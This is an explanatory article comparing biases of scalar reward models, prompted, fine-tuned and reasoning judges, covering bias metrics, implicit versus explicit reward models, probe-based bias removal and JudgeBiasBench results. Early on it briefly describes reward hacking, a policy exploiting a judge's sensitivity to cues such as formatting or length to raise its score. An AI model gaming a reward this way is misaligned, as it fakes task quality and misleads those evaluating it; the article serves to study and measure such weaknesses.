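# How biases differ between scalar reward models, generative judges and reasoning judges

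## The kinds of judge and how their biases are measured

A judge is a model that scores or compares a language model's responses. In evaluation, a judge replaces the human raters who would otherwise read thousands of answers to compare chatbots. In training, the judge's score is the reward. The language model being trained, called the policy, produces responses, and an algorithm makes it more likely to produce responses that score well. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agree.

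They also found that verdicts changed with surface cues, which are features that should not affect the verdict, such as length, formatting, tone, a citation or the order in which two responses appear. A judge that reacts to these cues can rank the wrong chatbot first. In training the damage can grow, because the policy earns reward for producing the cue. A policy that raises its score by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better is reward hacking.

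Judges work in different ways, and a cue that affects one may not affect another. A judge's bias profile is the pattern of its sensitivity across many cues. Comparing profiles takes some care because judges differ in the input they receive and the kind of output they return.

### What each judge receives and returns

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an AI assistant how far it is from Paris. Response A explains that it can't answer because an AI has no physical location. Response B, "I am not sure how far I am from Paris," implies that the assistant has a location but doesn't know the distance. The dataset behind the example marks A as the better response.

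A **scalar reward model** receives the question with one response and returns one number. Developers make it by replacing the text output of a language model with a "head", a small final layer that produces a single score. Some papers call it a discriminative judge or a classifier. Suppose it gives A a score of 2.1 and B a score of 0.7. The usual training data are pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one, and the usual training loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into the probability that one side wins:

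P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r is the score. The gap between the two scores is 1.4, and sigmoid(1.4) is about 0.80, which is the probability the model gives to A. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the human choice, so it is 0.22 if people chose A and about 1.6 if they chose B. Training lowers this loss over many pairs. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding 5 to both scores changes nothing, and a 2.1 from one reward model cannot be compared with a 2.1 from another.

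The formula also shows how a cue can do harm without changing a verdict. Suppose bold headings add 0.9 to B's score. The gap shrinks to 0.5 and the probability falls to 0.62, but A still wins. An evaluator who looks only at winners will miss this bias, even though a policy trained on the raw score would gain 0.9 for using bold headings.

A **prompted generative judge** is a general-purpose language model instructed to judge responses and write its verdict as text. Zheng and colleagues' standard prompt contains the question and both responses, and lists six qualities to consider, including accuracy and depth. It instructs the judge to ignore the order and length of the responses and to write a short explanation followed by a letter. Lukassen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 nearly the same prompt with the Paris pair, adding a sentence that claimed 90% of people preferred B. The model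 wrote three short paragraphs, one of which dismissed the majority claim as irrelevant, and chose A.

A **fine-tuned generative judge**, such as JudgeLM, Auto-J or Prometheus, can take the same input and also writes text, but its developers have trained it further on examples of judgments. For the Paris pair, it might return the letter A with a sentence comparing the responses, or a score for each response, depending on the format it learned.

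A **reasoning judge** is a generative judge that produces an extended chain of reasoning before its verdict. On the Paris pair, it might write several hundred words on whether an AI has a location and what each response implies about it, then output the letter A. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini work this way when used as judges. The line between reasoning judges and other generative judges is blurred, because the standard prompt already includes an instruction to explain, and Zheng and colleagues wrote a variant for maths questions with an instruction to solve the problem before comparing the answers.

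A **typed decision model** returns a probability for each allowed answer in one pass and writes no text. Jev 1.13, a commercial model of this type, gave probabilities of 0.93 to A and 0.07 to B on the Paris pair, with the false majority claim in place.

A **rubric grader** checks a response against each item in a list of criteria and combines the results into a score. If every criterion is yes or no, it is a checklist grader. A checklist for the Paris question might ask whether the response says that an AI has no location, whether it corrects the false premise and whether it is polite. Response A would meet all three criteria and score 1.0, while B would meet only the last and score 0.33. Lukassen and colleagues did something similar by asking Jev six separate questions, one for each quality in the judging prompt, and averaging the answers. The six probabilities for A ranged from 0.78 to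 0.92, with a mean of 0.87.

A **reference-guided grader** also receives a reference answer and decides how well the response matches it. With the reference "I am an AI and have no location", it would accept A and reject B. When the question has one correct answer, as in arithmetic, such a grader is usually called a verifier.

These categories overlap. A reasoning judge can work from a rubric, and a fine-tuned judge can receive a reference answer. A result about "rubric graders" may therefore depend partly on the model that reads the rubric.

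### Pointwise and pairwise judging

A judge can score one response alone (pointwise) or choose between two responses shown together (pairwise). Scalar reward models normally work pointwise. Generative judges can do either, though most bias tests use them pairwise.

Zheng and colleagues saw drawbacks in both pairwise comparison and single-answer scoring. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of chatbots being compared, while single scores may miss small differences and shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise judging can also introduce position bias. In one case, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and chose whichever came first, each time giving greater detail as the reason.

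A judge that scores responses separately cannot make this mistake. It computes r(A) from a prompt that does not contain B, so r(A) − r(B) is the same whichever response is scored first. The same is true of a generative judge that grades one response at a time. Some other bias tests don't apply to these judges either. For example, the sentence "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better" has no meaning in a prompt with a single unlabelled response. Lukassen and colleagues left reward models out of their study because five of the nine published bias tests they used do not apply to judges of this kind.

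An average over "all biases" can cover different cues for different judges. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, a set of altered response pairs that covers twelve cues. The overall figure for a generative judge averages all twelve, while the figure for a scalar judge averages nine.

### Errors and biases

A judgment bias occurs when a cue that doesn't affect the quality of a response changes the judge's verdict. This differs from a judgment error, in which the judge wrongly assesses the quality because it lacks knowledge or reasoning.

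Zheng and colleagues give an example of an error and an example of a bias towards length. The error occurred when GPT-4 compared two responses that gave totals for a bookshop purchase. It correctly worked out subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295, the figure in one of the responses, instead of $280. It found the correct total when it had to solve the problem without seeing the responses. To test for length bias, they took an answer containing a two-item list and put a reworded copy of the same two items in front of it. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version as more detailed, though it contained nothing new.

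Zhou and colleagues formally distinguish bias from error. An ideal verdict depends only on Q, the task-related quality of the responses, but an actual verdict may also depend on Z, the irrelevant attributes of the responses, and on C, the context around them. Bias is a systematic change in the verdict when Z or C varies and Q stays fixed. Zhou and colleagues therefore reject some earlier uses of the label "bias". For example, *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents twelve bias tests under the name CALM, including "fallacy oversight", which checks whether a judge notices broken reasoning. Zhou and colleagues count a failure to notice it as an error, because the judge has misread quality.

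The weakest part of the definition is its assumption that Q stays fixed. Researchers usually have a language model rewrite a response, for example in an angry tone, but an angry explanation of a maths problem may also be less clear. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the emotional rewrites in their tests, and add that some of the invented citations are implausible, so a judge may be right to mark them down. Zhou and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro recheck their rewritten pairs and discarded those where its choice differed from the human one. This removes gross failures, but Gemini-2.5-Pro is also a judge with its own biases.

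### Three metrics on one set of verdicts

Bias tests of this kind compare a judge with itself, before and after someone adds a cue. Three metrics recur.

- **Bias sensitivity rate**, from Zhou and colleagues: the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong once the cue is present.
- **Robustness rate**, from Ye and colleagues: the share of all verdicts that stay the same after the cue, right or wrong.
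- **Excess**, from Lukassen and colleagues: the share of verdicts that the cue changes, minus the share that change when the evaluator simply sends the same prompt again. It equals the consistency rate (the share of verdicts that survive a plain repetition) minus the robustness rate.

A hypothetical judge compares 100 pairs of responses, each with a known better response, and picks the better one in 80 pairs on the original prompts. It is somewhat inconsistent when given the same prompt again, and it tends to mark down responses that contain citations. The evaluator sends every prompt four more times: once unchanged, once with an irrelevant note that has no effect on this judge, once with a fake citation added to the worse response, and once with the citation added to the better response instead.

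| Prompt | Right → wrong | Wrong → right | Right afterwards | Bias sensitivity rate | Robustness rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt again | 8 | 8 | 80 | – | – (consistency rate 0.84) | – |
| Irrelevant note | 8 | 8 | 80 | 8/80 = 10% | 0.84 | 0.84 − 0.84 = 0 |
| Citation on worse response | 4 | 14 | 90 | 4/80 = 5% | 0.82 | 0.84 − 0.82 = 0.02 |
| Citation on better response | 36 | 2 | 46 | 36/80 = 45% | 0.62 | 0.84 − 0.62 = 0.22 |

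The irrelevant note has no effect on the judge's verdicts, yet the judge shows a bias sensitivity rate of 10% and loses 16 points of robustness, entirely because it is inconsistent. Only the excess is zero. A judge that tossed a coin would have a bias sensitivity rate of 50% for any cue.

GPT-4-Turbo had a robustness rate of 0.818 in the position test of Ye and colleagues, meaning that about 18 verdicts in 100 changed when the responses were reordered. Its consistency rate, measured by repeating the same prompt, was 0.856 on the same dataset, so the order of the responses accounts for about 4 of the 18. ChatGPT's rates were 0.566 and 0.906, which gives a position bias of 34 points beyond chance. Ye and colleagues published both rates but treated any changed verdict as a sign of bias and did not subtract the changes expected by chance. The choice of metric can also change how judges rank.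 The median typed decision model of Lukassen and colleagues looked steadier than the median 2026 generative judge in eight of eleven tests by robustness rate, but in three by excess over chance.

Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the original prompts, so nobody can compute the excess over chance flips from their results. They do report flips in both directions, and chance alone should produce about as many from wrong to right as from right to wrong. GPT-3.5-Turbo had 1,087 verdicts turn wrong and only 118 turn right, a strong pull towards the altered response. For Claude-3.7-Sonnet the counts were 384 and 291, so much of its bias sensitivity rate of 10.2% may not reflect such a pull. Those flips need not be chance either. A scalar reward model returns practically the same number for the same text, yet Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had 288 flips one way and 243 the other, so the edits themselves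 must have caused them.

In the table, a fake citation on the worse response appears to improve the judge. Accuracy rises from 80 to 90, and the bias sensitivity rate is lower than for the note that had no effect. The excess is only 0.02, because most verdicts already favoured the better response, leaving few for the citation to change. The same citation on the better response cuts accuracy to 46. Lukassen and colleagues observed this pattern in the median typed decision model, whose accuracy went from 0.66 to 0.81 with a fake citation on the worse response and to 0.41 with one on the better response. A benchmark that puts a cue only on the worse response will detect a bias towards the cue, but will overstate the accuracy of judges biased against it.

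The excess also has a minor flaw. It understates the effect of a cue on an inconsistent judge, because when the cue and chance both change a verdict, the verdict ends up where it started and the evaluator counts no change. If the cue and chance act independently, the true share is the excess divided by (2 × consistency rate − 1), which for the last row gives 0.22 / 0.68, or about 0.32. Lukassen and colleagues decided against this correction because the two are probably not independent and the division increases noise. They call an effect a bias only when the whole 95% confidence interval of the excess is above 0.05.

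### Three confounds

If a study finds that scalar reward models have a lower bias sensitivity rate than generative judges, the head that outputs a number may be the reason, but the two kinds of judge usually differ in three other ways as well.

Judges also differ in their **base model**, the language model from which the developers made them. The scalar judges that Zhou and colleagues tested come from models with about 8 billion parameters, while their prompted judges include Claude-3.7-Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, so comparing the two groups partly means comparing small models with large ones. Lukassen and colleagues held the base model fixed in one comparison. Under a false majority claim, Qwen3.8-27B, writing its verdicts as text, changed 6 of 100 verdicts beyond chance, while two typed decision models made from it changed 26 and 27. The researchers still could not tell whether the extra training,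 the form of the request, the missing explanation or the way of reading off the verdict was responsible.

**Training data** can affect bias more than the type of judge does. Zhou and colleagues trained scalar judges from one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a loss that pushes the score of the better response above that of the worse by a set margin. The judge trained on ordinary preference data had a bias sensitivity rate of 33.3%. Adding examples in which a wrong response carried an attractive cue lowered the rate to 14.4%, while changing the loss and keeping the ordinary data lowered it only to 30.4%. The added examples covered the same kinds of cue as the test, so the gain on unfamiliar cues is probably smaller. Still, the 19-point range within this one type of judge is larger than many of the differences reported between types.

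The last confound is the **response format**, which is whether the judge must score one response or choose between two, and whether it must explain its answer. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that generative judges favour long-winded and authoritative responses more strongly when they compare two than when they score each alone. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that adding assertive, wordy or flattering language flipped pairwise verdicts more often than pointwise scores, even though the prompt told the judges to assess only instruction-following. The judges also seldom declared a tie between responses of equal quality. When a judge has to choose, a negligible preference may decide the winner. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave two sets of responses scores that differed by an average of 0.19 points on a 10-point scale, which was not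 statistically significant. It still named winners in pairwise mode, and on many questions the winner changed from one run to the next.

Some evidence goes against scoring each response alone. Ye and colleagues chose pairwise tests because they considered scores without a reference answer easy to sway. Jeong and colleagues got better results on a standard benchmark with a hybrid than with pointwise scoring; the hybrid judge analyses each response separately before comparing them. The format clearly matters, but in most head-to-head studies the scalar model scores each response alone and the generative judge compares two, so the format changes along with the type of judge. Separating the two effects would require generative judges that also score one response at a time.

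## What theory and internal probes say about the output head

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, avoided these three confounds by training pairs of reward models that differed only in the formula that turns the model's internal state into a score. Both models in each pair started from the same language model and were trained on the same preference data with the same Bradley–Terry loss. Changing the formula altered how the reward models handled unfamiliar wording.

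### Explicit and implicit reward models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. After each token it computes a hidden representation, a long list of numbers that encodes the text so far. To predict the next token, it multiplies this list by a matrix with one row per token in its vocabulary and converts the results into probabilities.

"**Explicit reward model**" is Razin and colleagues' name for a scalar reward model. A single row of weights u, the linear head, takes the place of the matrix. The score is the dot product of u with the hidden representation h of the prompt x and the complete response y:

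r_explicit(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

An **implicit reward model** keeps the matrix and has no head. Its score measures how much more probable the response has become during training:

r_implicit(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y, token by token, in reply to x. The reference π_ref is normally the same model before training, and β is a fixed positive constant. With β = 0.01, the value in most of the experiments, a response whose probability has doubled scores 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.007. Direct preference optimisation, a common way to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, produces an implicit reward model as a by-product.

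Earlier studies found that implicit reward models rank new responses less accurately than explicit ones, which was puzzling because the two differ so little.

### How one training update spreads

Suppose the training data contain a question with "yes" as the better response and "no" as the worse. One update on this pair will also change the scores of responses that are not in the data, such as "sure" and "never". To calculate the size of these changes, Razin and colleagues assume that hidden representations stay fixed and training changes only the head or the matrix.

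For an explicit reward model, the score of an unseen response ȳ to a prompt x̄ changes by

Δr = η g × h(x̄, ȳ) · [h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)]

where y⁺ and y⁻ are the better and worse training responses, η is the learning rate, and g = sigmoid(r(y⁻) − r(y⁺)) is a positive factor that grows when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The tokens of ȳ affect the result only through its hidden representation. If "sure" has a representation close to that of "yes", its score rises too.

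For an implicit reward model, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token in ȳ with a token in a training response. Leaving out terms of order η², it is

Δr = η g β² × [Σ ρ(y⁺) h(x̄, ȳ before k) · h(x, y⁺ before l) − the same sum for y⁻]

where k and l are token positions. Each coefficient ρ equals 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 if not, minus the probability of each token in the other's position, plus the overlap between the two next-token distributions. For identical tokens ρ is positive. For different tokens it can be negative, and it tends to be when either would have been a likely choice in the other's place. Synonyms often fit that description.

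A made-up example with a four-word vocabulary shows the difference. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, "no" 0.3, "sure" 0.2 and "never" 0.1, so the overlap term is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.3. For "sure", ρ is 0 − 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.3 against "yes" and 0 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.3 = −0.2 against "no", so the net change is −0.1. For the explicit model, the hidden representations are (1, 0.2) for "yes", (−1, 0.2) for "no", (0.9, −0.1) for "sure" and (−0.8, 0.1) for "never".

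| Response | Change in explicit score | Change in implicit score |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" (better, in training) | +2.0 | +0.9 |
| "no" (worse, in training) | −2.0 | −1.1 |
| "sure" (unseen) | +1.8 | −0.1 |
| "never" (unseen) | −1.6 | −0.1 |

Each column has its own unit, so only signs and comparisons within a column matter. The explicit model learned something about "sure" and "never" from a pair that contained neither word, while the implicit model lowered both words' values by the same amount, so it still cannot rank them.

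That tie is an instance of a theorem. It assumes that hidden representations are fixed, every training response is one token long, both kinds of model can fit the training pairs perfectly, and the learning rate is below a stated limit. The test responses are single tokens that never appear as training responses. Under these conditions, gradient descent brings both models to perfect accuracy on the training pairs, but the implicit model's accuracy on the test pairs stays at exactly 0.5 throughout training. This is because each token has its own row in the matrix, and training never changes the rows of tokens absent from the training responses, so any two such tokens keep equal scores.

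The explicit model does better only if its hidden representations are suitable. Let u* be the shortest vector for which u* · [h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)] is at least 1 on every training pair. After enough training, the explicit model ranks correctly every test pair that u* ranks correctly. This protects it against changes of wording when the representations place synonyms close together, but not against surface cues that the representations also encode. If longer responses usually won in the training data and length has a clear direction in the hidden space, the head can learn to prefer longer responses and apply that preference to new ones.

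### Tests with paraphrased responses

The theorem's assumptions are far from practice, so Razin and colleagues also ran experiments in which they trained all the parameters. In the most controlled one, 80 training prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The better responses expressed agreement ("A truthful reply is yes") and the worse ones disagreement ("My judgement: no"). The test replaced these responses with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". Averaged over four base models, the explicit reward models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. The implicit ones ranked only about 2% correctly, although they ranked every pair correctly in the original wording. This is far below chance, so training had moved the paraphrases' rewards in the wrong direction, as expected when ρ is negative.

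An implicit reward model can evidently learn to judge responses without learning to generate them. This counts against a competing explanation, that learning is harder for an implicit model because raising a response's score also makes the model more likely to write it. Razin and colleagues tested this explanation on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit each point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, against 98.0% for the explicit model, but generated no valid routes itself.

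Razin and colleagues then compared the two types on ordinary preference data, using six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They also tested a reward model that scores a response by the probability it assigns to "Yes" after the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". Training raises the probability of "Yes" after better responses and of "No" after worse ones. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent. UltraFeedback is a set of general chat preferences, RewardMATH consists of maths solutions, and RewardBench is a separate benchmark with maths and code sections.

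| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | "Yes" probability | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 66.6 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1 | 61.6 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench maths | 98.8 | 91.8 | 51.5 |
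| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 56.3 | 51.7 |

The maths results support the theory most clearly. The explicit and implicit models did equally well on held-out problems, but the implicit model fell to chance on maths solutions from another source. The chat results support the theory less well. Paraphrasing lowered the explicit model's score by 6.5 points (75.2% to 68.7%) and the implicit model's by 6.7 (64.6% to 57.9%), so most of the gap was there before paraphrasing. Razin and colleagues reply that held-out chat responses already differ in wording from the training responses. That is plausible, but it makes the chat experiment a weak test of their explanation. They also don't explain why implicit models did better on maths and code after training on chat.

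### What carries over to generative judges

The "Yes" model behaved much more like the explicit model than the implicit one. It also ranked all the paraphrases correctly in the controlled experiment, and Razin and colleagues' formula for its updates again depends on the response mainly through a hidden representation. Whether a judge outputs a number or a word therefore seems to matter less than what the score is based on. The linear head's score and the probability of "Yes" both depend on the model's state after processing the whole response, while an implicit reward model adds up how likely it was to write each token in the response.

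An ordinary generative judge also gives its verdict after processing the whole response. It is not an implicit reward model, so the poor results of implicit models are not evidence that judges which write text are more sensitive to surface cues. The "Yes" model is more similar to a generative judge, but it gives no explanation and scores one response at a time. Razin and colleagues' formula allows for reasoning before the answer, though they left it out of their experiments. A reasoning judge generates several hundred tokens between the response and the verdict, and the update formulas do not show whether those tokens would weaken or strengthen a cue's effect. A paraphrase also tests only one kind of robustness, since a judge could rank reworded answers perfectly and still prefer the one with a fake citation.

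### Extreme scores and hidden-state norms

A weakness of the explicit formula is that the dot product depends on the lengths, or norms, of u and h as well as the angle between them. If the hidden representation h doubles in norm without changing direction, the score doubles. The Bradley–Terry loss encourages larger norms because it keeps falling as the gap between two scores widens, even after the model ranks the pair correctly.

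Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, identify widely dispersed hidden-state norms as the main source of over-optimisation in reward models. They define over-optimisation as accuracy that keeps rising on the training data and similar pairs while falling on unfamiliar ones. A pair can be unfamiliar because its prompt is new, because its responses come from language models that contributed nothing to the training set, or both. The paper tests all four combinations of familiar or new prompts and familiar or new response models, using a synthetic "gold" reward model in place of human preferences.

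Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty that pushes the scores in each training batch to sum to zero. The ordinary loss depends only on the gaps between scores and does not constrain their sum. The penalty discourages outlying scores, which reduces the spread of norms, although it does not cap them, because scores of +100 and −100 also sum to zero. Hong and colleagues report better robustness in all four settings and a gain of more than 5% on the complex tasks of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. When they trained a policy with the regularised model, its responses became 40% shorter and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, rose by 7%.

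The shorter responses suggest that the regularised model gave less reward for length, but the penalty does not target length or any other particular cue. Only judges with a linear head can give unbounded scores. A generative judge that grades from 1 to 10, or a model that returns a probability, cannot give one response a reward a hundred times larger than usual, though it can still grade the worse response higher.

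### Which biases a linear probe can remove

If a linear head picks up a cue through a direction in the hidden space, removing that direction should remove the bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried this in *One Bias After Another* on five scalar reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, a Llama-based model from the research institute AllenAI, and an older, weaker model based on DeBERTa.

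In one study, researchers averaged the hidden representations of responses that carry a cue and of matching responses that don't, then subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p, called a linear probe. Before scoring a response, they removed the part of its hidden representation h that lies along p, replacing h with h − (p · h)p. For a linear head with weight vector u, this subtracts (p · h)(u · p) from the score, so the correction is large only when the response carries the cue strongly and the head weights p heavily.

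The length test used school maths problems and measured how often each model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one of about 184 words. The correct answer was either concise, at about 171 words, or a padded version of about 477 words.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer (%) | Padded correct answer (%) | Padded, after removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
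| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones of the same length, and it preferred longer answers. The four newer models preferred shorter ones, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data curated against a preference for length. Removing the direction narrowed the gap for all five models, although the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. On the more varied responses of RewardBench 2, however, the newer models' scores still rose with length, and removing the direction strengthened that correlation for the AllenAI model from 0.37 to 0.44. The newer models may therefore penalise length only in padded maths solutions.

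Expressions of uncertainty had the largest effect that a probe could remove. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and the wrong answer was stated flatly. After removal, the penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points.

Removal worked less evenly across models for **position** bias. Even a pointwise score can depend on where the chosen option appears in a multiple-choice question. For DeBERTa, removal cut the standard deviation of accuracy on maths questions across positions A to D from 27.7 points to 4.3. Skywork-Llama-8B's standard deviation barely changed, from 7.6 points to 7.7.

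These corrections reduced general accuracy only slightly. Removing several directions at once lowered the mean score on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The practical benefit was also small. When each model chose the best of 64 answers to new maths problems, removing the length direction raised mean accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, and DeBERTa accounted for almost all of the gain.

Removing a direction can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues appended a statement of low, medium or high confidence to answers and measured how well the reward models' preference for high confidence correlated with choosing the correct answer. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing only half of each component left the Llama model's correlation at 0.35.

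**Sycophancy**, here meaning agreement with an answer the user suggests, was hard to remove. On questions the reward models otherwise answered correctly, a wrong suggestion from the user led Skywork-Qwen-8B to prefer the wrong answer 24% of the time and DeBERTa 63%, with the other models in between. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, removing the agreement direction cut this rate from 50% to 36% for the AllenAI model. It also cut the rate at which a correct suggestion led the model to prefer the right answer on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, from 83% to 37%. On maths questions, the removal increased agreement with wrong suggestions from 76% to 89%.

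The hidden representations help explain the failure. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one, and measured separability on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.77, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for separating long answers from short ones. The direction for agreement covers both helpful and harmful cases, so subtracting it affects both. Fein and colleagues also warn that correcting one feature can shift a bias to a correlated feature.

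Fein and colleagues also classify a preference for the **writing style of particular language models** as complex. To measure it, they computed how probable each response was under one language model compared with nine others, then correlated the result with the reward. The average absolute correlations were only 0.08 to 0.12, but individual ones reached 0.37. All five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This preference may partly reflect real quality, since the test did not hold quality fixed. The case for calling this bias complex is weaker than for sycophancy, because removing one direction reduced the separability of style to between 0.53 and 0.62, about as low as for most of the biases they call simple.

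## Scalar and generative judges tested on the same altered responses

Probes of hidden states cover only scalar reward models. Comparing these models with generative judges requires giving both the same altered responses, and few studies do this. Zhou and colleagues list ten studies of judge bias, of which only EvalBiasBench and their own JudgeBiasBench cover both kinds of judge. EvalBiasBench covers only the style of the responses, while JudgeBiasBench also covers claims in the prompt, the order of the responses and statements about the writer's gender or race.

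### How the benchmark alters responses

Zhou and colleagues drew 500 pairs for each of twelve cues from HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset in which people compared two responses to the same instruction. For every cue except length, they used only pairs in which the worse response was at most twice as long as the better one, so that a preference for long answers would not distort the results.

| Cue | Alteration | Pairs kept |
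|---|---|---|
| Length | Worse response becomes longer | 291 |
| Authority | Worse response cites a source | 380 |
| Formatting ("beauty") | Worse response gains headings and bold type | 304 |
| Assertiveness | Worse response sounds certain | 351 |
| Sycophancy | Worse response agrees with or flatters the user | 295 |
| Sentiment | Worse response takes on an emotional tone | 397 |
| Concreteness | Worse response gains figures and technical terms | 362 |
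| Gender | Better response opens with a statement such as "I am a woman" | 327 |
| Race | Better response opens with a statement such as "I am black" | 297 |
| Majority claim | Prompt claims that most people prefer the worse response | 500 |
| Apparent reflection | "Wait, wait, wait" appears between the better response and the worse one after it | 500 |
| Position | Worse response moves from second place to first | 500 |

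For the seven style cues, from length to concreteness, Gemini-2.0-Flash rewrote both responses. It added the cue to the worse response and weakened or removed it in the better one, with instructions not to change the content. In the assertiveness test, for example, it made the worse response more confident and the better one less confident. Editing both responses makes the test demanding, but it also makes it impossible to tell which edit changed a verdict.

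The position test detects only a preference for the first response, because a judge that favours the second would do better on the altered pairs than on the originals.

Gemini-2.5-Pro's recheck covered the first nine cues in the table and removed a third of the 4,500 pairs, leaving 3,004. It removed 35% of the gender pairs and 41% of the race pairs, even though adding an opening statement about identity doesn't change the rest of the answer. In many of these pairs, Gemini-2.5-Pro probably disagreed with the human annotators from the start. In others, the identity statement may have changed its judgment, in which case the recheck discarded pairs that would have revealed the bias.

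The filter may also favour large prompted judges over small scalar models. For these nine cues, it kept only pairs that a large prompted generative judge got right with the cue present, and other large prompted judges probably share some of that judge's preferences.

Two PhD students checked 100 of the surviving style pairs. They found the intended cue in 95 and judged that the originally better response was still better in 97. Formatting pairs kept their quality order least often, in 14 of 16 cases. The students could see the original human label, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

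### Results by cue

Zhou and colleagues tested eleven generative judges and seven scalar ones. Seven of the generative judges are general-purpose models prompted to judge, and the other four are fine-tuned for judging. All eighteen date from 2025 or earlier. The table gives the bias sensitivity rate in per cent for eight of them. The first five are prompted, Prometheus is fine-tuned, and the last two are scalar.

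| Cue | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini | Qwen3-8B | Prometheus-7B | Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | Llama-8B-Instruct-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11.2 | 13.0 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 41.2 | 51.2 | 12.5 | 38.2 |
| Authority | 3.1 | 5.8 | 10.6 | 5.6 | 12.9 | 62.5 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| Formatting | 22.1 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 13.7 | 22.4 | 53.2 | 22.2 | 35.2 |
| Assertiveness | 5.9 | 9.0 | 11.6 | 10.3 | 17.7 | 68.4 | 7.0 | 20.7 |
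| Sycophancy | 8.1 | 11.9 | 9.2 | 14.8 | 26.9 | 45.4 | 10.5 | 19.8 |
| Sentiment | 5.5 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 10.6 | 51.4 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| Concreteness | 1.7 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 12.5 | 68.6 | 7.8 | 18.9 |
| Gender | 10.3 | 13.4 | 8.9 | 18.9 | 21.7 | 27.8 | 19.0 | 32.5 |
| Race | 12.7 | 16.9 | 13.7 | 25.5 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 18.0 | 39.3 |
| Majority claim | 19.5 | 22.6 | 15.1 | 8.8 | 21.7 | 25.2 | – | – |
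| Apparent reflection | 11.9 | 8.7 | 11.4 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 15.2 | – | – |
| Position | 9.6 | 25.4 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 45.8 | 30.8 | – | – |

Each rate comes from a few hundred verdicts, so small differences within a row mean little. The larger differences show that judges with similar overall rates can have very different biases. o4-mini and Kimi K2 have overall rates of 12.3% and 12.4%, but length changed o4-mini's correct verdicts more than twice as often as Kimi K2's, while position changed Kimi K2's almost three times as often as o4-mini's.

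Even the most robust judges are vulnerable to formatting. It changed about 22% of correct verdicts for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, more than any other cue, while fake authority changed fewer than 4% for each. Some of the changes caused by formatting may be reasonable, because headings can make an answer more useful and the human check was least favourable for this cue.

### A comparison over the nine shared cues

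Zhou and colleagues conclude that prompted general-purpose judges are more robust than specialised ones. Their overall figures are not a fair test of this, because 1,500 of the 4,504 pairs used to test generative judges involve three cues that apply only to those judges.

Weighting each cue by its number of pairs reproduces the published overall figures to within a tenth of a point. The same weighting can therefore give a rate for the nine shared cues alone:

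rate over nine cues = Σ (pairs for the cue × rate for the cue) / 3,004

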